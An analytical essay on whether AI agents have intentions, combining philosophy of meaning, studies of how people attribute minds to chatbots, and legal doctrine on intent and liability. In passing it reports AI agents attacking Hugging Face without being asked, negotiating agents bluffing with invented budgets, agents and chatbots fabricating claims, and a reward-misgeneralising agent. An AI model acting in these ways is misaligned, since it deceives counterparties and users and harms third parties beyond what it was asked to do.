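Priya wanted to walk in the mountains before she typed anything, whereas the agent's aim began with her request. This difference is partly a matter of degree. An agent can have reasons for its subordinate aims. For example, it may look for a low fare because the user asked for a cheap flight. Some agents also start tasks in response to events, such as drafting a reply when an urgent email arrives, although a person has usually told them to.

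Priya can also drop the aim. But if she forgets to tell the agent she left watching fares, it may buy a ticket for a trip she no longer intends to take. Agents can abandon a means that fails, and some refuse requests. It is much less clear that an agent would give up a task because something else had come to matter more.

Priya usually knows what she is doing without having to infer it, which Anscombe called practical knowledge. She loses some of this advantage when she delegates. She knows that she is having a flight booked, but has to read the confirmation email to find out that she has bought insurance. Models seem to have some access to their own states, but it was unreliable in the experiments with injected concepts.

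Finally, Priya is responsible for the booking. If the dates are wrong, she loses the money and has to explain herself to Jonas. An agent can explain a choice and correct a mistake, so giving reasons is also a matter of degree. But current agents don't bear the consequences, because they have no money of their own to lose and, as *Agents Aren't Agents* notes, no stake in their reputation.

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* supports treating some of these differences as matters of degree. It distinguishes several types of intention by complexity and timing. It argues that some internal states of artificial systems have some properties of low-level intentions, which help correct an action when necessary. An agent that corrects a date it has mistyped might have an intention of this kind without having anything like Priya's plan for July.

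### Acting only together

The philosopher Luciano Floridi claims that language models can act without being intelligent. Van Lier replied in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023) that such models do not act alone. A model produces no text without a prompt, and it produces useful text only if somebody chooses the prompt well, checks the result and corrects it. She concluded that the user and the model form a *collaborative agent*, an idea she took from Sven Nyholm's work on automated cars and weapons. The model works under the user's supervision and authority, so the pair as a whole does not lack intelligence.

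The need for a prompt only weakly supports this view, since a human assistant may also wait for a request and then act on his own. The user's supervision supports it more strongly. If Priya revises every sentence of a letter that a model drafts, it makes sense to say that she and the model wrote it together and that the letter reflects her intentions.

But van Lier limited her claim to the systems of that time, and people now give agents work without supervising each step. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes tasks that last days or weeks, in which the agent watches for changes, retries after failures and follows up, though the paper does not measure how often people check on it. The attack on Hugging Face is a stronger counterexample because nobody had asked the agents for it, so it was not any user's supervised act. One could call it collaborative only in the sense that people had built and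 started the agents, which would also make an employee who robs a customer a collaborator with whoever hired him.

Working unsupervised does not show that a system has intentions, since a dishwasher also runs by itself. Van Lier discusses laboratories in which an AI system proposes hypotheses, designs experiments and runs them with robotic equipment. The system does work that only researchers could do before, but its training and physical constraints, such as the reach of a robotic arm, limit what it can do. Van Lier leaves open whether this is autonomy or only a higher level of automation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a later review to which she contributed, calls such systems "agentic tools". They can pursue goals with some autonomy, but their objectives depend on how people design and use them, and the term does not imply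 that they have intentions like ours.

### Who means what the agent writes

Suppose Priya has an AI agent write to a mountain hut, and the warden receives this message: "Two beds for 8 July, please. We are vegetarians." Priya asked for the beds, but the agent made up the claim about being vegetarian. The warden understands both sentences, yet it isn't obvious that anyone meant the second.

Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language, explained meaning in terms of intention in 1957. If Priya leaves her muddy boots in the hall so that Jonas will conclude that she has been walking, she intends him to believe something, but she is not telling him. Her plan works even if he thinks the boots are there by accident. On Grice's account, to mean by her words that she has been walking, she must intend three things:

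1. that Jonas come to believe it;
2. that he recognise that she intends him to believe it;
3. that this recognition be part of his reason for believing it.

Priya meets similar conditions for the beds. She intends the warden to reserve them, and to do so partly because he recognises that she wants him to. She has no such intention about vegetarian food. If the agent has none either, then nobody meant anything by the second sentence, even though it has a meaning in English.

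Researchers disagree about whether a model can have intentions of this sort. As Freire and colleagues report, Montemayor argued that GPT-3 had no communicative intentions because it had no communicative goals and could not take part in a joint activity. Attah replies that models may have such intentions in a weak sense, which requires only some freedom within a system of choices. Freire and colleagues doubt that a large range of possible outputs is enough. Their doubt is reasonable, because Grice's conditions concern what the speaker wants the hearer to recognise, and a system can have many sentences available without wanting a hearer to recognise anything.

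Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a broader argument with the story of a highly intelligent octopus. It listens in on two people stranded on separate islands, learns to predict their messages and then impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but fails when a good reply depends on circumstances it cannot observe. Bender and Koller conclude that exposure to the form of language alone does not give access to meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and communicative intentions. Their argument is stronger for a model trained only on text than for an agent that can look up whether the hut has free beds, although looking this up does not give the agent an intention to be understood.

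Names make the dispute more precise, because a name has to refer to a particular person. Saul Kripke observed that a person can refer to Einstein even if all he believes about him is the false claim that he invented the atomic bomb. He got the name from other speakers, who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Einstein. Steffen Koch argues that language models join such chains when they train on what people have written.

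*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects this, arguing that training uses people's posts only as data about sequences of words, much as someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books can ignore what Kant meant. It holds that a model's answers have meaning because its designers intended it to produce true ones. Similarly, a bank's automatic email to "Samuel" can refer to a father rather than to the son who shares his name and email account, even if nobody at the bank has either man in mind. It also holds that an accidental duplicate of a model, with no training on human writing, would not be stating truths.

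The comparison with counting is too weak, because a model has to distinguish Tom Jones the singer from Tom Jones the lyricist of *The Fantasticks* to predict text about them well, while a count of "and" does not distinguish Kant from A. J. Ayer. The paper grants that a model has implicitly acquired a semantics and a conception of the world. The designers' intentions explain why a false answer is a failure, but not which Tom Jones an answer concerns, because the designers may never have thought of either. In the bank's case, the customer's form supplies the link to one Samuel. The model's link to one Tom Jones probably has to come from what people wrote about the two men, which brings the view closer to Koch's.

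The user's intentions cannot fully explain what a model's words refer to either. If Priya asks who wrote the lyrics of *The Fantasticks* and the model replies "Tom Jones", she cannot be the one who meant him, since she did not know the answer. In *Reference without intentions in large language models*, Pepp (2025) considers the possibility that a model's words refer without such intentions. If so, a model can name the right man without meaning to. Freire and colleagues similarly point out that even if Grindrod is right that a model's words are about things because they have a function in the language, the model need not be using them intentionally.

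### How readily people see intentions in chatbots

People's judgements vary with what they think they are talking to. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, had 59 people read short dialogues in Chinese. In one, someone says that she ate fried chicken all day and gets the reply "You eat so healthily!" The researchers wrote all the replies, but told 29 participants that they came from an AI companion and 30 that they came from a person. Both groups took such replies as irony more often than anything else, but the AI group did so less often than the other group (634 times against 842) and took them as misunderstandings more often (455 times against 177). A brain response that researchers associate with working out an ironic meaning was also weaker in the AI group.

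When asked directly, people ascribe little intention to chatbots. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 470 Americans without specialist knowledge rated language models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). "Having intentions" fell into a group of mostly emotional capacities that averaged 1.75, compared with 4.60 for cognitive ones such as remembering things. Participants who first watched a video of under five minutes presenting the models as companions rated the mostly emotional capacities 2.15 on average, compared with 1.62 for everyone else. These averages cover the whole group of capacities, so they show only roughly how people rated intentions. A second experiment with 604 people, nine months later, replicated the effect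 of the video.

Other surveys also find that people attribute limited agency to AI. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities and placed AI systems between inanimate objects and ants in agency, which includes planning and acting. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), participants gave chatbots moderate agency on average, but the most common reason they gave for their views on responsibility, cited by about 39 per cent, was that chatbots are just code. By contrast, Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that 67 per cent of participants in another study allowed that ChatGPT might have some consciousness. That finding is about consciousness rather than intention, and allowing a possibility takes less conviction than giving a high rating.

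### Why ascription is weak evidence

People also ascribe intentions where there are none. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers of a film of moving triangles and circles described pursuit, conflict and escape. One evolutionary explanation, which Freire and colleagues discuss, is that mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator is much less dangerous than missing a real one. Conversation makes people especially likely to ascribe intentions. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, credited it with understanding and empathy.

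People can attribute a belief to a robot without thinking that it really has one, as Datteri (2025) notes in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*. *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* gives the example of a user who finds it easier to think of a virtual assistant as "intending" to optimise her schedule than to understand its code. Researchers can also use such language loosely. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises some for writing that models "understand that they are scheming" when their findings do not justify the claim.

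There is also a more general reason. Evidence supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For people's ascriptions, the relevant ratio is

P(people ascribe intentions | the system has them) / P(people ascribe intentions | it does not).

If two chatbots wrote exactly the same words but only one had intentions, users who saw only the words would ascribe intentions to both equally often. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, so the users' verdict would give no reason to favour the hypothesis that a chatbot has intentions over the hypothesis that it lacks them. The words themselves may be evidence, but then it is better to study them directly than to count people's reactions to them.

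An interpretationist should agree. *Re-imaging the intentional stance* stresses that, on Dennett's view, a system can qualify without anyone perceiving a mind in it. Freire and colleagues discuss a more promising argument from Cappelen and Dever, that the impression of a real speaker soon disappears when people use ELIZA but lasts with current models. An impression that survives long acquaintance deserves more weight than a first reaction, because the user has had more chances to see the system fail. But Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might just strengthen the illusion. To tell which is happening, one would have to check whether predictions based on the supposed intentions keep coming true.

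People's reluctance to attribute intentions is no better as evidence. The participants who thought the remark about fried chicken was an AI's misunderstanding were wrong, because the researchers had written it to be ironic.

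## How the law assigns intent when a machine does the act

Users can be wrong about whether a chatbot means what it writes, but that often makes no difference in a contract dispute. In December 1952, over drinks in a Virginia restaurant, A. H. Zehmer wrote on the back of a bill that he and his wife would sell W. O. Lucy their farm for $50,000, and both of them signed it. He later said it had been a joke. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the state's highest court made the couple sell because a reasonable person in Lucy's place would have thought they were serious. Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* uses the case to show that contract law relies on intent to separate binding agreements from jokes and social promises. Judges look for that intent in what people say and do rather than in what they privately meant.

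American statutes take the same approach to software. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut law under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. So if Priya's booking agent buys a 6 a.m. flight she would never have picked, an American court might well hold her to the purchase, because she chose to let software buy tickets for her. The court would not have to decide whether the agent intended anything.

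### Intent in tort and criminal law

In tort, the law under which people sue for injuries, a defendant who commits an intentional wrong faces wider liability, has fewer defences and sometimes must pay punitive damages. The defendant need not have wanted the injury. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a chair just before a woman sat down. Washington's Supreme Court held that he had committed an intentional wrong if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been. Tort law's "intent" therefore includes what criminal lawyers call oblique intent. Negligence requires no intent, only a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken.

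Criminal courts usually require a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, ranks four mental states from most to least blameworthy. Bob's fire can illustrate them:

- **Purpose.** Bob burns his garage in order to destroy Alice's car.
- **Knowledge.** He burns it for the insurance, aware that the fire is practically certain to destroy her car.
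- **Recklessness.** He burns leaves beside the garage on a windy day, aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk to her car, and carries on.
- **Negligence.** He burns the leaves without noticing the risk, although any reasonable person would have noticed it.

Only negligence requires no awareness on Bob's part. Jurors cannot observe awareness, so they infer it from what he did and what he must have seen.

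### Convicting a company

A company has no awareness either, but American courts have convicted companies for more than a century. In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway company whose employees had paid illegal rebates. Courts usually treat an employee's act and state of mind as the company's own, provided the employee was doing the company's work. They sometimes also add together what different employees know. One bank clerk may know that a customer has withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash, and another that the bank must report such withdrawals. In 1987 a federal appeals court allowed jurors to combine such knowledge and attribute it to the bank. The law can therefore treat a bank as knowing something that no single employee knows, much as the committee on lorries could reach a conclusion that most of its members rejected.

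This method does not transfer easily to machines. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that it still relies on a culpable human whose intent a court can impute to the company. When a learned system does the act, there may be no such person. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and instead charged the safety driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they barely control.

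### Judging the people behind the program

Ayres and Balkin think that today's AI programs do not have intentions the way humans do. If liability depended on a program's intentions, a company could escape it by replacing an employee with software. They want courts to prevent this in two familiar ways. A court can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or it can apply an objective standard, by asking whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. If a human professional would owe a client the highest standard of care, as some financial advisers do, a company that uses a program for the same job should owe it too.

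Ayres and Balkin also argue that courts should not simply insist on a guilty mind when a program does the act. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person accused of making threats had some understanding that his words were threatening. The Court reasoned that otherwise, people unsure of what the law allowed might keep quiet about things they were entitled to say. Ayres and Balkin argue that this concern does not apply to a program, which has no political liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

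A company worried about damages could make its chatbot refuse to discuss any politician's record, which would deprive users of lawful information. Ayres and Balkin respond that courts do not normally give a speaker more protection just because listeners want to hear him, and they expect a negligence standard to leave room for useful products. Whether the standard left that room would depend on how much care judges required.

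Their case for judging the owner's care would hold even if the premise in their title were false. An AI agent that formed intentions in Bratman's full sense still would not have a citizen's liberty to speak, and its owner could still have tested it better.

### A chatbot that invents crimes

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to list a senator's crimes, and it produces five convictions with dates, all false. Under American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", which means the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. On Ayres and Balkin's view, the senator could never win if she had to prove this about the chatbot, because it has no such state of mind.

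One proposal is to compare a chatbot to a defectively designed product instead of a careless journalist. Its developers would have a duty to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test the system, keep it up to date and warn users when an answer is especially likely to be false or damaging. A warning would not excuse a bad design. If one company trained the model, another adapted it and a third offered it to the public, each would have duties matching its part in the work.

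Judge Learned Hand's classic formula for negligence gives a rough idea of how much care is enough. A defendant is negligent if

*B* < *PL*,

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a filter would cost the developer $200,000 a year and prevent 40 damaging falsehoods, each causing $10,000 of harm on average. It would avoid $400,000 of harm, so leaving it out is negligent. If it would prevent only ten falsehoods, it would avoid $100,000 of harm, and the developer could reasonably do without it.

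The user is a person with her own intentions, so the ordinary rules apply to her. If she wrote the prompt to get damaging material about the senator, whether true or not, and then published the result, Ayres and Balkin would count that as actual malice. If she just published the list without checking it, she may have been careless, since people ought to know that chatbots make things up.

In 2023 the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, finding that a reader in the journalist's position could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. The court considered the company's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors, and did not need to determine what ChatGPT had meant.

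### Intent as a tool for allocating responsibility

Gervais and Nay go further than Ayres and Balkin in arguing that legal intent was never simply a description of someone's mental state. Courts use it to decide which agreements are binding, whom to blame and which risks call for stricter duties. So a court may treat a machine's conduct as intentional under one legal doctrine and not another, without deciding whether the machine has a mind.

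They separate this from the question of whether a machine should be a legal person, with rights and duties of its own. They think it should not be, because nobody can punish or shame a machine and a company could use it to deflect blame. Their model is the rule that makes an employer liable for what an employee does at work. In 2024, for example, a federal appeals court treated the recommendations in TikTok's feed as TikTok's own expression, so the company could not claim the immunity that American law gives platforms for what other people post.

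Gervais and Nay draw too much from the fact that jurors infer intent from conduct. Conduct is evidence of intent, as a fever is evidence of an infection, but jurors still have to decide whether the intent was there. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man had taken spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and said he thought the government had abandoned them. The Supreme Court held that the jury had to decide whether he really thought so, because if he did, he was not a thief, even if the taking looked like theft. Gervais and Nay's account fits contract law, where Zehmer's private thoughts did not matter, much better than it fits theft.

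They concede some of this by refusing to ascribe *mens rea* to machines. In criminal cases they would look at the decision to deploy a system. Someone who releases it knowing of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of serious damage may be reckless even without foreseeing the particular harm. Someone who avoids testing it to stay ignorant of the risk may be no better off, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a charge of recklessness against any individual would depend on what that person knew about the risk beforehand.

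### Fifty broken servers and a hundred negotiations

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to find out whether AI agents behave in ways from which courts infer purpose in people.

In one experiment, Gervais and Nay told an agent to build a web server that checked its users' identities. They sabotaged it with missing software, blocked files, conflicting network settings and a configuration that became corrupted partway through, and randomly varied the order and severity of these failures over fifty trials. The agent often failed, but it never switched to a different goal and hardly ever repeated a command that had failed. It finished most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together. Gervais and Nay suggest that this forced it to start again, for instance in another programming language, instead of patching what it had. In several trials that they counted as abandoned, the agent had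 written complete code but the sabotage prevented it from running the code.

In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence. The buyer was told to keep the cost low and the terms flexible and to get access to the source code, and the seller was told to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. All one hundred negotiations ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds. The agents came up with contract terms that nobody had suggested, and they bluffed by inventing budget limits and costs.

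The agents adapted, but the fact that they never changed goals is less impressive, because the experiment offered no rival goal. Similarly, we would learn little from watching Priya plan her trip to Norway if nobody had shown her photographs of Split. Fifty trials without a change are also compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate of nearly 6 per cent. The agents that bluffed might have invented a budget because they had read many accounts of haggling, in which buyers usually mention one. An experimenter could test this by guaranteeing the buyer its price and checking whether it still claimed to be short of money.

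Gervais and Nay acknowledge that they tested only some aspects of autonomy, in controlled settings that do not represent all systems, and that the results do not establish consciousness or moral agency. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering, which they present as more evidence of autonomy. But this means an AI agent helped evaluate the work of AI agents. Other researchers would also find the results hard to check, because Gervais and Nay do not name the model they tested or give its completion rates.

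From this they derive five factors that should make a court more willing to treat a machine's conduct as intentional. The court should consider how far the system acts on its own initiative, whether it keeps to a goal despite obstacles, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is, particularly if children use the system.

### Agents that must obey the law themselves

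Most legal scholars ask whom to blame after a machine has done harm. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI*, want designers to prevent the harm by building agents that refuse to break the law, at least where the stakes are high. They are especially concerned about governments, because legal immunities often protect officials from being sued afterwards. They think an AI agent should have a duty to refuse an illegal order, whereas a human employee merely has no duty to obey one. They answer the objection that an agent is only a tool by arguing that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

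Many laws turn on mental states, however. A trader commits a crime by making a false statement to obtain property only if he knows it is false or is reckless about it. O'Keefe and colleagues think that an agent may well have the relevant states, since an intention is arguably, in large part, a plan or disposition to further some end. They also suggest several ways for courts to proceed without settling this:

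- Treat an agent as knowing whatever was in its input, much as courts treat a company as knowing what is in its own records.
- Use the reasoning the agent wrote out, with caution, because such reasoning may not reflect what produced the act.
- Use evidence from inside the network, as methods for reading it improve.
- Leave the mental element out. An agent would break a modified law against deceptive trading if it made a false statement and a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm.

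They are not confident that any one of these is best, and would let judges and juries combine them. The last is the simplest, and it works well where the act is harmful in itself. An agent that never makes false statements to get people's money cannot commit this kind of fraud, whatever its state of mind. That approach works badly where only the intention makes an act criminal. Anyone may buy a crowbar, but carrying one to burgle a house can be a crime. An agent that orders tools for a builder could not refuse to order crowbars and still be useful to him. It would need to track what the crowbar was for, including its user's purposes and perhaps its own.

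### Tracing an act back to its makers

Mukherjee and Chang propose a method for identifying who is responsible when a machine's independence makes that unclear. In their example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot sets up several smaller agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for the copying, the developer sells a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the agents.

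An investigator using their method looks for three kinds of evidence about the system. The goals its makers gave it serve as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. The investigator places these in a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems influenced one another, and uses it to divide the blame among developers, companies that adapted the model, companies that deployed it, and users. In CreatorBot's case, one path might lead from the developer's choice of reward, through CreatorBot, to the copying. If the developer had rewarded it for getting round copyright protections, that would be evidence of a purpose to infringe. If the system had flagged the copying as a risk in its logs and nobody had acted, the logs would be evidence that the developer could have foreseen it. If the user had typed only a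 harmless request, she would bear little blame.

A reward is good evidence of what engineers chose to encourage but weaker evidence of what the trained system pursues. The first CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the coin that had earned its rewards. This matters less to Mukherjee and Chang than it would to a philosopher, because they are asking about the engineers. Their use of foresight has a more serious problem. They suggest that a developer who trains a model on documents describing a risk cannot later claim ignorance of it. But a large language model's training data describes nearly every risk, so this rule would make almost any harm foreseeable. A logged warning about the particular danger is much better evidence of foresight. Mukherjee and Chang leave courts to decide how far the rule should go.

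### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act partly avoids the problem of assigning intent by covering the effect of a technique as well as its objective. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive, techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must considerably reduce a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

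Because the Act includes the words "or the effect", a regulator does not have to prove that anyone aimed at the distortion. Suppose a shopping assistant learns from sales figures to tell anxious customers that an offer is about to expire, and some of them take out loans they cannot repay. Perhaps no engineer asked for this and the model has no aim at all, but the regulator can still rely on what happened to the customers. The Act's preamble adds that the company need not have intended the harm.

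The regulator still has to prove, among other things, that the technique caused the decision and that the harm was serious. Because of the word "purposefully", a company could also argue that nobody chose the false deadline on purpose. A neighbouring clause without that word bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities because of their age, disability or social or economic situation, again with the objective or the effect of distorting their behaviour. The regulator would have an easier case if the assistant had singled out customers already in financial trouble.

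Violating the ban leads to fines, which do not compensate the customers. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier for victims of AI systems to prove causation but later withdrew it, so victims must rely mostly on other laws.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American case on chatbots and harm concerned Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months in an intense emotional relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. As Gervais and Nay explain, she argued that the chatbot's makers had designed something whose foreseeable behaviour was dangerous to vulnerable users, especially minors, and had failed to add adequate safeguards. She did not argue that the chatbot meant to harm him.

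The defendants replied that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, saying she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She also allowed a product liability claim to proceed. That claim was based on the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than on the ideas the app expressed. The ruling was preliminary, so it did not establish that the design was defective or had caused the death.

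No court will decide that in this case, because the parties settled in January 2026. CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide* reported that they had not disclosed the terms. Duffy's (2026) *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Character.AI had already stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. On 13 October 2026, Dupré's (2026) *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* reported that the company was bankrupt. Attributing a machine's conduct to its maker does little for an injured person if the maker cannot pay. Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance and shared compensation funds because negligence is hard to prove when a system is opaque and adaptive, but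 these measures could also help when a maker cannot pay.

Gervais and Nay write that when a chatbot built to keep users talking does so by exploiting their emotional vulnerabilities, the harm is the design goal successfully carried out. This blurs the distinction between intended results and foreseen side effects, which the fixed-outcome test preserves. A company that wants long conversations may intend its users' attachment, because attachment keeps them talking. A user's despair does not benefit the company, so it is at most a foreseen side effect. This does not excuse the company, because negligence and product liability do not require intent to harm.

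### Whether the verdict is about the machine

A court's finding that a machine acted intentionally would often be no evidence that the machine has intentions, because the court would have made the same finding about a machine that had none. If Priya had used a simple script that buys the cheapest ticket every Monday, she would be bound by its purchases just as she is by her agent's, although hardly anyone thinks the script intends anything.

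The finding of intent can also change while the machine stays the same. Under Gervais and Nay's factors, the case for treating a chatbot's conduct as intentional becomes stronger when a company moves it from an accounting firm to an app for children, and weaker if researchers find a way to explain what the network does. Neither change alters the network's weights, just as moving Dennett's vending machine to Panama changed nothing inside it. Gervais and Nay accept this variation, and say that a system might count as acting intentionally in tort but not in criminal law. That is sensible if the aim is to divide responsibility among people, but what the machine itself intends could not vary in this way.

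In both the TikTok and Character.AI rulings, the court's description of the output left the company open to a lawsuit. The TikTok court treated a feed's recommendations as the company's own expression, while the Character.AI court declined to treat a chatbot's sentences as speech. The rulings do not contradict each other because the legal questions were different.

Two of the five factors, initiative and persistence, concern the machine. The evidence behind a verdict can also reveal more about the machine than the verdict does. Lawyers can demand training records, logs and test results that a company would never have published, and an expert witness could run the fixed-outcome test on the system. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal depends on such evidence more than the other proposals do, because its purpose is to control what agents do next. A judge can rule that an agent "knew" everything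 in its input, but if the agent never used the relevant sentence, the ruling will not help an engineer stop it from doing the same thing again.
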